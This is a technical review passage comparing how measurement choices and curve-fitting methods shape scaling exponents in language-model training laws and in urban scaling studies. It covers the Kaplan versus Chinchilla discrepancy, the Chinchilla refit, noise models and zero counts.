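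The choice of count also affects how fast loss appears to fall as compute grows. Kaplan's group reported an exponent of 0.057 for loss against compute, while the Chinchilla fits imply 0.155 to 0.178 for the part of the loss above the irreducible level. When Pearce and Song left out the embeddings, used only small models and fitted a formula with no irreducible loss, they got 0.066 to 0.069 from simulated Chinchilla data. They advise researchers to report total parameters and total compute, and to include an irreducible loss in the formula.

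### Warm-up and tuning

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) investigated the same puzzle experimentally in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They analysed more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They reproduced Kaplan's procedure, then changed it step by step.

| Procedure | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
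|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's procedure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune each model size separately, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The starting values are close to the 0.88 that Kaplan's group measured before correcting for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates. The correction lowered the exponent to 0.73.

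The last layer turns a network's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, so it has as many parameters as the embedding table. Kaplan's compute estimate ignored it. The omission hardly matters for the largest model in the experiment, which has 902 million parameters with the layer and 826 million without it, but the smallest model drops from 5.2 million to 0.33 million.

Warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warm-up of 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens. For small models on small budgets, the best training run was about that long or shorter. These models had to train on extra tokens to finish the warm-up, which made the best model size look too small at low budgets and the slope too steep. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of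 warm-up tokens equal to the model's number of parameters.

Hoffmann and colleagues had offered a different explanation. Kaplan's learning rate was scheduled to decay over about 130 billion tokens, so any shorter run ended while the updates were still large. Porian's experiment gives little support to this explanation. Matching the decay to each run moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final version reached 0.5 without any decay. Decay lowers the loss but does little to change how a developer should divide a budget.

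With Kaplan's batch size of about half a million tokens, the best small models trained for only a few hundred updates. In the final step, Porian's group tuned the batch size, learning rate and one other optimiser setting separately for each model size. The resulting law, extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute budget, predicted a best model size within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

### Where the two explanations agree and part

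Both studies support the Chinchilla exponent, find that learning-rate decay has little effect on it, and fault Kaplan's treatment of the vocabulary tables. Pearce and Song correct that treatment by adding the embedding table, which takes up memory but needs almost no arithmetic, while Porian and colleagues add the last layer, which needs a lot. The two corrections largely coincide because the tables are the same size and some models use a single table for both jobs.

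The studies differ on how much of the gap the counting method explains. In Pearce and Song's simulation, the counting method and the small models are enough to raise the exponent from 0.51 to 0.78. In Porian's experiments, counting the last layer accounts for less than half of the total fall in the exponent, and warm-up and tuning account for most of the rest.

Part of the disagreement comes from different starting points. Pearce and Song set out to explain the corrected figure of 0.73, while Porian's group began from the uncorrected 0.88. When Porian's group kept the tuned settings but restored Kaplan's count and long warm-up, the exponent was 0.72. On that comparison, the count and the warm-up together explain the whole gap, so the main difference left is the warm-up, which Pearce and Song did not examine. The simulation also includes far smaller models, in which embeddings make up nearly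 all the parameters.

Porian's evidence is better for estimating how much each cause contributed, because it comes from real runs with about a thousand times the compute of Pearce and Song's. Even so, the estimates may depend on the order in which the group made its corrections. Pearce and Song show that the distortion follows from the arithmetic, whatever happens in training. On either account, the distortion fades as models grow, because the last layer becomes a negligible part of the network and a fixed warm-up becomes a small part of the run.

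Agreement on the exponent has not settled how many tokens a developer should use for each parameter. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, a study from Meta, propose the formula

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla form. With any other k, the benefit of extra data depends on model size, as in Kaplan's joint formula. The extra exponent reduced prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in most of the tests. At the largest current budgets, the best tokens-per-parameter ratio differs by a factor of 100 between the two formulas.

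### The parallel with city boundaries

The arithmetic in both reconciliations is the same as for a redrawn city boundary, though neither mentions cities. Leaving embeddings out of the parameter count is like drawing the boundary tightly around the core. It changes the exponent because embeddings make up a larger share of the parameters in small models than in large ones.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper do not match the network dimensions listed beside them. Counts calculated from those dimensions with a standard formula differ from the published ones by 4% to 15%. They refitted the law with the published counts, the formula's counts, and a third set that nearly reproduces the published ones. The choice made no meaningful difference, and the best ratio stayed at about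 20 tokens per parameter.

They then distorted the counts on purpose. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the prefactor but not the exponent α. Adding a constant to every count changed α, which rose from 0.20 to 0.48 as the constant went from about −40 million to +40 million parameters. Raising the counts to a power s, which stretches or squeezes the range of sizes, divided α by s almost exactly. The formula for redrawn city boundaries, (b + d)/(1 + c), predicts this result, with d equal to zero because the loss has not changed and 1 + c equal to s.

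The range of sizes also matters in both fields. The exponent for French manufacturing jobs differed with and without small towns, and Kaplan's count would have had little effect on the exponent in a sample of only models with billions of parameters.

Disputes over model size are easier to settle than disputes over city boundaries. Anyone who knows a network's dimensions can recount its parameters exactly, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) converts older scaling laws to total parameters before using them. Porian's group could also separate the effects of warm-up and parameter counting through controlled training runs, which have no urban counterpart. The rival counts eventually agree because embeddings shrink to a tiny share of large models, whereas a city's commuter belt does not become negligible as the city grows.

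### What to count now

Researchers do not agree on how to count a model's size. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that 15 do not explain how they counted parameters or compute. Not everyone has accepted Pearce and Song's advice to count everything. The Chinese developer DeepSeek compared three measures of size. Porian and colleagues report that DeepSeek predicted loss at large scale best with a measure that leaves out the last layer but includes the compute used for attention, the step in which a network relates each token to earlier ones.

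Size is harder to define for many newer models, which use a mixture-of-experts design. Their layers contain many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Such a model can be measured by its total parameters, which it must store, or by its active parameters, which it uses for any one token. Compute depends mainly on the active parameters. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) notes that adding experts increases the total but requires almost no extra compute.

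Total and active parameter counts can even move in opposite directions. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) finds, at each of five compute budgets, that a sparser model, which uses a smaller fraction of its parameters at a time, should have more total parameters but fewer active ones. A study that reports only one count can therefore make the best model seem to be growing when it is shrinking by the other count.

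Neither total nor active parameters are enough alone to explain a mixture-of-experts model's performance. In *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026), total parameters explain 93% of the variation in performance and active parameters explain 64%. A formula with both explains 99%, but the two counts are so closely correlated that their separate effects are hard to estimate. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) treats them as separate variables. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) leaves embeddings out of its active count, as Kaplan's group did.

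Switching between total and active parameters changes only the prefactor if every model in the series activates the same fraction of its parameters. If larger models activate a smaller fraction, the exponent changes too. For example, if total parameters grow 1,000-fold across the series while active parameters grow 100-fold, an α of 0.34 for active parameters becomes 0.23 for total parameters. Training larger models will not remove this difference, because inactive experts, unlike embeddings, need not become a smaller share of the model.

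Like parameters, tokens are not uniform, because tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, differ in how much text they put in each one. Li and colleagues therefore suggest measuring data in characters when a study compares tokenizers. A tokenizer that puts 10% more text in every token reduces all the token counts by the same share, which by itself shifts only the prefactor. The tokenizer also changes the loss per token, so *Predictable Scale* (2025) compares model families by bits per character, which is the loss per token multiplied by the number of tokens per character.

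A larger vocabulary also makes embeddings matter up to larger model sizes. One model in *Predictable Scale* has 1.1 billion non-embedding parameters, and embeddings make up 17% of its total, whereas Pearce and Song's relation gives about 4%. The vocabulary tables in *Predictable Scale* are about four times as large for a given width, so the size at which embeddings become negligible varies between models.

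When training text is repeated, D could mean all the tokens a model processes or only the distinct ones. DeepSeek found an exponent of 0.58 on OpenWebText2 and attributed it to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on the same collection. They suspect that DeepSeek's runs went through the text more than once, but they did not test this. When the training text is synthetic, 6ND leaves out the compute that another model used to write it.

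The formula 6ND also leaves out attention. For the 2,048-token passages in Porian's experiments, including attention added 10% to 21% to each model's effective size. The exponents barely changed, since the addition was similar for small and large models. But attention takes more computation as passages get longer. By Kaplan's formulas, it takes as much as everything 6ND counts once the number of tokens in the passage is 12 times the network's width, or about 98,000 tokens for a width of 8,192. Li and colleagues warn that 6ND may fail for models that handle 128,000 to a million tokens at once.

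Finally, all these laws include only the compute for training a model, not the compute for using it. Producing a token takes about a third of the compute of training on one, so generating about 4.2 trillion tokens with Chinchilla would take as much compute as training it did. Developers who expect heavy use therefore have a reason to train a smaller model on more text than the compute-optimal split would give it. The compute used to answer can also vary between questions. When a model writes ten times as many tokens before answering one question as it does before another, it uses roughly ten times the compute, but a graph of performance against training compute puts both answers at the same point on the horizontal axis.

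## Can city data tell a power law from its rivals?

A city's output can grow faster than its population without following a power law. Output per head might rise quickly among small cities and then level off, or each doubling of population might add a fixed number of dollars per head instead of a fixed percentage. A study that fits only a power law cannot distinguish it from these alternatives, however carefully it draws the city boundaries. *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (Shalizi, 2011) fitted several other curves to American data and found that they did about as well as the power law.

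### Totals and output per head

Shalizi fitted a least-squares line to the logarithms of total output and population for 366 metropolitan areas, using their 2006 gross product. The slope was 1.12, with a 95% interval of 1.10 to 1.15, which agrees with the result from Bettencourt's group. The R², the share of the variation in log output that the line accounts for, was 0.96.

Dividing the power law by population gives output per head, Y/X = aX^0.12. On a log scale, each city's error is the same for output per head as for total output, because the division subtracts log X from both the data and the prediction. The typical error is about 26% in both cases, but R² for output per head is only 0.24.

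R² falls because it compares the errors with the total spread of whatever is on the vertical axis:

R² = 1 − (variance of the errors) / (variance of the quantity predicted)

Total output varies far more between cities than output per head does, mainly because the largest cities have more than a hundred times as many people as the smallest. Output per head ranges from about $15,000 in McAllen, Texas, to $78,000 around Bridgeport, Connecticut. Errors that are small compared with the variation in total output can therefore be large compared with the variation in output per head.

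Shalizi then worked out what R² would be if output per head had nothing to do with city size. Total output is population times output per head, so

log Y = log X + log(Y/X)

If the two terms on the right are unrelated, their variances add up, and a line with a slope of exactly 1 has

R² = var(log X) / [var(log X) + var(log(Y/X))]

For these cities the result is 0.94, so almost all of the 0.96 would remain even if big cities were no more productive than small ones. A plot that shows slopes of 1 and 1.12 side by side, as *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) does for American cities, is more informative than the best fit alone.

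### Curves that fit as well

Shalizi fitted three other curves to output per head. The spline is a flexible curve that takes its shape from the data.

| Curve | R² for output per head | Typical error | Output per head in ever larger cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same value everywhere | 0 | 30% | Constant |
| Power law | 0.24 | 26.1% | Rises by a fixed percentage per doubling |
| Logarithmic | 0.23 | 26.3% | Rises by a fixed amount per doubling |
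| Logistic | 0.26 | 25.7% | Levels off |
| Spline | 0.29 | 25.3% | No fixed form |

When Shalizi converted the three rival curves back to city totals, they all had an R² of 0.96 and were almost impossible to distinguish by eye from the power law.

Shalizi simulated city output from the logistic curve, using the real populations and the real amount of scatter, and fitted a power law to the totals. The median slope was 1.12, 95% of the slopes lay between 1.10 and 1.15, and the median R² was 0.96. All of these match the real data, so the same results could also come from cities whose output per head stops rising above a certain size.

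The logistic curve even fit slightly better than the power law. If the power law were true, a gap this large would appear only about 1% of the time. Shalizi gave this result little weight because the scatter is large and the sample of 366 cities is small.

Bettencourt and colleagues accept that rival curves often fit as well as a power law, and they show why by expanding it as a series:

X^(b−1) = 1 + (b−1) ln X + ½[(b−1) ln X]² + …

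The first two terms are a logarithmic curve. If X is measured in multiples of a mid-sized city and b = 1.12, the third term is only about 0.06 for a city 20 times larger or smaller, much less than the scatter. Bettencourt's group also fitted a power law to walking speeds measured in 15 cities, towns and villages, whereas the psychologists who collected the data in the 1970s had fitted a logarithmic curve. The speeds ranged only from 0.7 to 1.8 metres per second, and the two curves nearly coincide over such a narrow range.

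### The dispute over per-head figures

Shalizi concluded that the appearance of strong scaling was largely an artefact of using totals. Bettencourt and colleagues do not accept the per-head fit as the decisive test. They treat city-wide totals as the primary measurements because, in their view, wages and crime vary so much within a city that no average location or person exists. They also concede that totals and averages often contain equivalent information. As the algebra above shows, switching between them changes how good the fit looks but not whether the power law holds.

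A low R² is also compatible with a reliable slope. It means that population predicts a single city's output per head poorly, because most differences in output per head have other causes. The slope describes an average over all the cities, and its interval excludes simple proportion on either axis. Shalizi agrees that output per head tends to rise with size, but considers the relation too loose to call a scaling law.

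The loose fit matters for the proposal to rank cities by their distance from the scaling line instead of by output per head. Shalizi found a rank correlation of 0.87 between the two measures, so switching measures would leave the order of American cities broadly the same.

Gómez-Liévano, Vysotsky and Lobo (2018) showed in *The Urban Wage Premium* that per-head figures can mislead when they come from small samples. Wages are roughly lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve and a few people earn far more than everyone else. A small sample of workers will probably miss these high earners, while a large one will include some. Average pay then seems to rise with city size even if every city draws its workers from the same pool. The effect appears when the variance of log wages is more than twice the logarithm of the number of workers sampled in the smallest city.

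The researchers tested this on more than six million Colombian wages. In random samples of 1% of workers or less, larger municipalities seemed to have a wage advantage of 7%. The advantage was just as large after they shuffled workers at random among municipalities, which should have removed any real effect. This artefact is unlikely to explain Shalizi's slope, because the American figures are estimates for whole metropolitan areas, each built around a core of at least 50,000 people.

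### Size or industry?

Shalizi offered another explanation for the upward trend, based on central place theory, which geographers developed in the 1930s. A surgeon needs a large population to draw on, and a professor of surgery needs a larger one. Specialists therefore gather in a few big cities that serve the smaller ones around them. Shalizi added four industries' shares of local output to the power law: information technology, finance, professional services and company management. The exponent for output per head fell from 0.12 to −0.003, with a standard error of 0.028, and R² rose to 0.39. For cities left out of the fit, the model also predicted better than the power law did, and dropping population from it made no appreciable difference.

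This analysis covered only 133 cities because the government withholds figures that would reveal individual firms' business. Filling the gaps with estimates did not materially change the results.

Bettencourt and colleagues call controlling for industry "redundant". In their view, larger cities have more specialised industries because they are larger, so doing so removes part of the effect of size. Shalizi had already considered this explanation and found it implausible, since it implies that adding people to a city would automatically change its mix of industries.

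No comparison of cities in a single year can settle the point without further assumptions, according to Kirkley (2026), in *Detectability limits of scaling laws*. Suppose each city has its own prefactor, so that a financial centre can stay above a factory town of the same size. An analyst who prefers a slope higher by 0.1 can lower each city's log prefactor by 0.1 × log X and reproduce every figure exactly. A slope of 1 then fits as well as a slope of 1.12. The least-squares slope in such a snapshot tends towards

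b + cov(log a, log X) / var(log X)

where a is now the city's own prefactor. This equals b only if prefactors are unrelated to size, and a snapshot cannot test whether they are. Kirkley's limit is deliberately strict, because it allows the prefactors to take any values at all. Following the same cities over several years removes the ambiguity, since one prefactor cannot absorb a change of slope at several different sizes.

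### What least squares assumes about noise

In *Is this scaling nonlinear?* (2016), Leitão, Miotto and colleagues kept the power law as a description of the average city and varied the assumptions about how cities scatter around that average. Fitting a line to the logarithms by least squares gives the most likely slope if the cities are independent and their deviations from the line follow a bell curve that is equally wide at every city size. Under these assumptions, a village and a metropolis are equally likely to miss the line by 20%.

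This assumption also determines how much weight each city gets in the fit. In Brazil, the 201 largest of 5,565 municipalities hold half the population, while the smaller half hold only 8%. A fit that gives every municipality equal weight mostly describes small places. Leitão and colleagues point out that this helps explain why exponents change when researchers redraw boundaries or raise the minimum city size, since both steps mainly affect small places.

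To relax the assumption, they let the variance of the noise depend on the average through a second exponent, δ:

variance = γ × (average)^δ

With δ = 2, the typical percentage deviation is the same at every size, as in ordinary least squares on logarithms. With δ = 1, a city whose expected output is 100 times another's has one-tenth the typical percentage deviation, so the fitted curve has to pass close to the largest cities.

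Two of their five models have lognormal noise, with δ either fixed at 2 or estimated from the data. Two have Gaussian noise (a bell curve in the original units), with δ either fixed at 1 or estimated. The fifth assigns each dollar, patent or theatre to a person, whose chance of receiving it depends on the size of their city. The table gives the exponents for 6 of their 15 datasets.

| Quantity | Lognormal, δ = 2 (least squares) | Lognormal, δ estimated | Gaussian, δ = 1 | Gaussian, δ estimated | Assigned to people |
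|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US output | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.14 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| US road length | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| UK income | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.06 |
| European theatres | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.47 | 1.14 | 1.09 |
| European cinema attendance | 1.46 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| Brazilian AIDS deaths | 0.74 | 0.61 | 1.13 | 0.81 | 1.04 |

For the same data on theatres, least squares gives an exponent of 0.91 and the Gaussian model with δ = 1 gives 1.47. That gap overstates the uncertainty, because the Gaussian model with δ = 1 was not the best model for any of the 15 datasets. But the more flexible Gaussian model gives 1.14, so the choice of model still affects whether the estimate is above or below 1.

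Leitão and colleagues then fitted each model twice, once with a free slope and once with the slope fixed at 1. A free slope can never fit worse, so they compared the fits by the Bayesian Information Criterion, which penalises extra parameters:

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

L is the likelihood, the probability that the fitted model assigns to the observed data, k is the number of free parameters, and n is the number of cities. A lower BIC is better. For 381 American cities, freeing the slope adds ln 381, or 5.9 points, to the BIC penalty. Leitão and colleagues accepted nonlinear scaling only if freeing the slope lowered the BIC by more than 6 after this penalty, which corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of the free slope. They called the scaling linear if the BIC rose, and treated a fall of less than 6 as inconclusive.

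After comparing the best lognormal and Gaussian models for each dataset, they classed four datasets as linear, four as superlinear, three as sublinear and four as inconclusive. American output was superlinear under all five noise models, good evidence that its slope does not depend on the noise assumption. The other classifications are less secure because statistical tests rejected all five models for 12 of the 15 datasets. The BIC comparison also doesn't settle Shalizi's question, because it compares one power law with another whose slope is 1. Cities that followed the logistic curve would probably pass it too.

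Bettencourt and Lobo defend ordinary least squares by arguing that deviations in most urban systems are approximately Gaussian on a logarithmic scale. Shalizi tested this claim for the output of American cities and rejected it. When the deviations aren't Gaussian, the estimated slope still approaches the right value as the sample grows, but the usual confidence interval is unreliable.

### Cities with a count of zero

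Zero has no logarithm, so least squares on logarithms must leave out every city with no patents or no theatres. This can bias the slope. Suppose small counties have 0.2 charging stations each on average. If the stations are scattered at random, about four in five of these counties have none and drop out. The rest have at least one each, so their average is more than five times the true average for small counties. This raises the left end of the fitted line and flattens its slope.

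Wadell, Guttenberg and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Super-linear Scaling Behavior for Electric Vehicle Chargers*, which used data on 3,143 American counties, 43.8% of which had no charging station. Least squares on the counties with stations gave an exponent of 0.83. A negative binomial model, which is designed for counts and can include zeros, gave 1.17 for all the counties. The two methods also weight counties differently, but that seems to matter little here, because both gave 0.77 for petrol stations, which only 1% of counties lacked.

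The effect is not always so large. *Explaining the Prevalence, Scaling and Variance of Urban Phenomena* (2016) covers 43 quantities and reports that count models did not change its estimates dramatically. Finance and Cottineau (2019), in *Are the absent always wrong?*, treat zeros as a source of bias separate from boundaries and fitting methods. Bettencourt and colleagues argue that a town with no murders in one year can still follow the scaling law, since its expected number of murders can be above zero.

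Leitão and colleagues criticise the removal of places with zero counts as arbitrary, but they removed them too, because their lognormal models cannot handle zeros. For AIDS deaths, this left only 1,812 of the 5,565 Brazilian municipalities. They concluded that these deaths scale sublinearly, as one would expect if dropping the zeros had inflated the figures for small places, though they did not test this.

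### Comparing cities in pairs

Barthelemy (2019), in *Tomography of scaling*, tried to avoid the choice of a noise model by comparing cities two at a time. For any pair, the local exponent is the slope of the line between them:

local exponent = log(Y₂/Y₁) / log(X₂/X₁)

If a single power law holds, local exponents should settle on one value as the ratio between the two cities' populations grows, because noise in output then changes the exponent less. If one city's output is 20% too high, the local exponent is off by 1.9 when the populations differ by 10%, but by only 0.04 when they differ by a factor of 100.

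Barthelemy applied the method to Leitão's 15 datasets. For American output, the local exponents settled near the fitted 1.11. In reply to Shalizi, Barthelemy also examined output per head, for which the local exponents settled near 0.11 and R² was 0.42. He found that New York was the most consistent reference point for the other cities. Scaling from New York with an exponent of 1.13 predicted the output of 98% of the cities to within a factor of two.

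These results support a real effect of size, but the last one is weaker evidence than it looks. By Shalizi's figures, assuming the same output per head everywhere gives a typical error of only 30%, so that guess would also come within a factor of two for nearly every city. The 72,390 pairs formed from the 381 cities are also not independent, since those with the largest population ratios all involve the same few giant cities.

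The method is more useful for showing where a single exponent fails. For European theatres, local exponents were near 1 when comparing cities whose populations differed by less than a factor of 40, and lower for more unequal pairs. Barthelemy found that these data also fitted a threshold model, in which cities below about 20,400 people have no theatres and the number rises in a straight line above that. Data on British railway stations, which Leitão and colleagues had classed as linear, suggested a threshold of about 30,000 people.

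A linear relationship with a threshold can look like superlinear scaling. For American patents in 2005, Barthelemy fitted a power law with an exponent of 1.35 and a line with a threshold near 10,500 people. Both fits had an R² of 0.85. On logarithmic axes, the threshold line has a slope of about 1.27 at a population of 50,000 but only 1.01 at a million. The power law implies that doubling a city of a million raises patents per head by 27%, while the threshold line implies about 1%. Barthelemy still judged American patents superlinear, because the local exponents settled near 1.35.

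### Beyond the range of the data

Bettencourt and colleagues prefer the power law partly because of what the logarithmic curve implies for very small towns. A logarithmic curve that agrees with Y/X = aX^0.12 at populations of 100,000 and 10 million differs from it by only 4% at a million, too little to detect amid the scatter. But in a town of 1,000, the logarithmic curve gives less than half the power law's output per head, and at about 200 people it reaches zero.

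Bettencourt and colleagues found such vanishing points at 257 people for Japanese income and 14,454 for Brazilian murders. They fitted both curves to murders in Brazil's metropolitan areas and compared the results with data from smaller municipalities. The power law matched those data reasonably well, but the logarithmic curve failed.

This is a better test than any R², because it uses data from outside the fitted range. But it changes the unit of analysis from metropolitan areas to municipalities, which the group does not otherwise accept as proper cities. It also does not rule out the logistic curve, which does not reach zero in small towns and differs from the power law mainly at the top of the range. And a threshold can be reasonable for some quantities, as the theatres show.

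The choice of curve matters most in long-range forecasts. The 2007 paper by Bettencourt's group included a model in which superlinear output drives population growth. The model's population becomes infinite at a finite date under a power law, but under a logarithmic curve it always remains finite, though it grows extremely fast. Bettencourt and colleagues calculate that the two paths are very hard to tell apart until shortly before that date, and Shalizi calls such extrapolations "speculative at best".

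A high R² within the range of the data does not show which curve will hold outside it, whether the curves describe city output or a neural network's loss. If two curves differ by less than the scatter within that range, they have almost the same R², even if they diverge widely beyond it. Telling them apart requires less scatter, many more observations or a wider range of sizes.

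## Can training data pin down a neural scaling law?

Training runs scatter much less than cities do, so they can rule out some curves that city data could not. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* compared power laws with exponential decay, in which the loss settles at its floor much sooner. For small language models trained on web text, the power law's mean squared error was 11 times smaller than the exponential's when the models varied in size, and 53 times smaller when they varied in the amount of training data. But an exponential is very different from a power law, which makes it easier to rule out than closer alternatives. Researchers who choose the Chinchilla form still have to estimate its five parameters (E, A, B, α and β) together, and very different values can fit the same runs almost equally well.

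### The floor under the loss

Leaving out E is the simplest way to get an exponent wrong. With unlimited data, the Chinchilla form shrinks to L = E + A/N^α. On logarithmic axes, the steepness of this curve at any model size is

α × (L − E) / L

The fraction is the share of the loss that a larger model could still remove. Where that share is one half, the steepness of the curve is half of α.

With Hoffmann and colleagues' values (E = 1.69, A = 406 and α = 0.34), a model with 10 million parameters has a loss of 3.38, and one with a billion has a loss of 2.04. A straight line through these two points on log-log axes has an exponent of 0.11, less than a third of the true one. Extended to a trillion parameters, the line gives a loss of 0.96, far below the floor of 1.69, while the curve gives 1.72.

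*On the origin of neural scaling laws* gives a real example from six models in Pythia, a family of open language models all trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving the floor out of the formula nearly halved the exponent and made the mean squared error almost ten times larger. According to the paper, this omission can easily understate exponents by more than a factor of two, and an exponent of 0.07 published in 2020 may be too low for the same reason.

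Subtracting the floor and then fitting a straight line works only if the researcher already knows the floor accurately. In the example above, the removable loss falls from 0.35 at a billion parameters to 0.16 at ten billion. Setting E too low by 0.1 gives an exponent of 0.24 between those sizes, while setting it too high by 0.1 gives 0.61. The published estimates of E for the Chinchilla data differ by more than 0.1.

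A constant can also distort the apparent exponent in city data. Barthelemy's threshold line for American patents looked superlinear because it subtracted a constant, whereas adding a constant makes the neural exponent look too small. This parallel is an inference from the two formulas.

### The Chinchilla data, refitted

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula has the best model size growing as compute to the power β/(α + β), and they gave that power a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues doubted that about 400 training runs could give such precision. They recovered 245 of the runs from the positions and colours of the points in a published graph, with each loss accurate to within about 0.01. They then excluded five runs with unusually high losses, all with fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, and repeated the fit.

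| Quantity | Original estimate | Refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| Power for the best model size | 0.454 | 0.513 (0.02) |

The floor and the data exponent changed by far more than chance would explain. The changes in A, B and α were not statistically significant, partly because the runs only loosely determine A and B. The standard error in the last row gives a 95% interval of about 0.48 to 0.55, which includes 0.5, the equal split between model size and data from Hoffmann's other two methods.

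One of the original study's lead authors confirmed the main cause. The group had averaged the fitting errors over all runs instead of adding them up, and with their optimiser's settings this made the search stop before it reached the best values. They estimated the uncertainty by repeating the fit on random resamples of the runs. Those searches also stopped early, close to where they had started, so the results were almost identical and the confidence interval was narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that a properly estimated interval this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, since the width shrinks only with the square root of their number.

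Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the main text of the Chinchilla paper introduced a further error, raising the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

The errors also affected the practical advice. The original values imply that a developer with Chinchilla's compute budget should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20. The corrected values imply about 20, which removes this contradiction from the original paper.

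Later checks on the same data support the correction. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) used a separate method to read 115 points from the graph. It estimated the exponent at about 0.50, with an interval more than 40 times wider than the original. Starting each repeated fit from the values of the first, a common shortcut, reproduced the narrow interval. Schaeffer and colleagues tested three ways of counting the parameters and found that the best tokens-per-parameter ratio falls by only 0.6 to 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute, which is too little to distinguish from a constant ratio with these data.

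*On the origin of neural scaling laws* compared the Chinchilla formula with two general-purpose methods, kernel regression and a small neural network, which learn the shape of a curve from the data. Using 240 of the 245 recovered runs, the study fitted each method to a random 80% and tested it on the rest, repeating this 20 times. Both alternatives had almost half the mean squared error of the Chinchilla formula. Fitting a separate curve for each model size gave data exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, whereas the Chinchilla formula assumes one value for all sizes.

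The study recommends replacing the formula with such methods. But its held-out runs covered the same range of sizes as the runs used for fitting, so the test measured how well each method interpolates, not how well it extrapolates. The formula's weaknesses also had little effect on how a compute budget would be split between parameters and tokens. The neural network gave exponents of 0.48 for parameters and 0.50 for tokens, compared with 0.51 and 0.49 from the formula.

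The 20-to-1 advice therefore holds up well for Chinchilla's own runs, but it may not apply to other text and training recipes. Videau and colleagues estimated the best ratio from Farseer, a collection of 404 more recent runs, without assuming any formula. The best ratio fell by about 28% for every tenfold increase in compute. The law they fitted to their own runs implied that it should rise.

### Equally good fits

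Outsiders can rarely repeat a fit as Besiroglu's group did. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 give a numerical scaling law, but only 28 describe how the curve was fitted. Analysis code is available for 19 papers, and scores or trained models for 17. The laws were fitted to between 4 and several hundred data points, with fewer than 50 in most papers that report the number. Only 13 of the 51 papers used any model with more than 2 billion parameters that was trained for the study. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far beyond its data a law remains accurate.

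A small sample matters more because the best fit often doesn't stand out clearly from the others, as Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) show in *Ambiguous Fits*. The usual procedure starts a search from each point on a grid of possible parameter values and keeps the best result. Mlodozeniec and Frei applied it to four published training ladders, including the Chinchilla data, then looked for other values of the five parameters that fitted at least as well.

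These alternative fits agreed closely over the range of the data but diverged beyond it. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the most pessimistic fit required 14 to 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic one to reach the same loss, depending on the ladder.

Such factors arise because loss falls slowly as compute increases. By Besiroglu's fit, lowering the loss by 1% at Chinchilla's scale takes about 2.1 times the compute. Two forecasts can therefore look almost the same on a graph of loss and still imply very different amounts of compute.

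Part of the spread came from poor searching. To measure how much, Mlodozeniec and Frei used branch and bound, which divides the possible parameter values into boxes and calculates the smallest fitting error that any values in a box could have. If that error is higher than the error of a fit already found, the method discards the whole box. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats the calculation, until no remaining box could hold a much better fit. The errors from a grid close to the usual one were 2% to 180% above the overall minimum found this way.

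A better search for the best fit narrows the range of estimates but may not eliminate it. On an artificial dataset, two fits had errors within 1% of the smallest possible, but the compute they implied differed by a factor of 75. Shalizi's rival curves for American cities posed the same problem, but these two fits use the same formula, so choosing the right formula would not remove the ambiguity.

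### Runs at a single tokens-per-parameter ratio

The choice of training runs can leave a neural scaling law ambiguous. Developers often train a series of increasingly large models at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, such as 20, because they plan to use that ratio for the final model. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues prove in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) that such a series cannot reliably separate the effect of parameters from the effect of data.

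The algebra is short. If every run has k tokens per parameter, then D = kN. When the two exponents are equal, the Chinchilla form becomes

L = E + (A + B/k^α) / N^α

A and B now appear only inside the bracket. The runs can determine the bracket's value, but any A and B that give that value fit equally well.

Suppose both exponents are 0.3 and every run uses a ratio of 20. Since 20^0.3 is about 2.46, setting A and B both to 400 makes the bracket 400 + 163, or 563. Setting A to 200 and B to 891 also gives 563, from 200 + 363. The two laws predict the same loss for every model in the ladder, so more runs at that ratio, at any model size, can't show which law is right.

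At a ratio of 200, the first bracket falls to 482 and the second to 382, so the reducible losses, the part above the irreducible loss E, differ by about 21%. For a model with a billion parameters, the reducible loss is 0.96 with the first bracket and 0.76 with the second.

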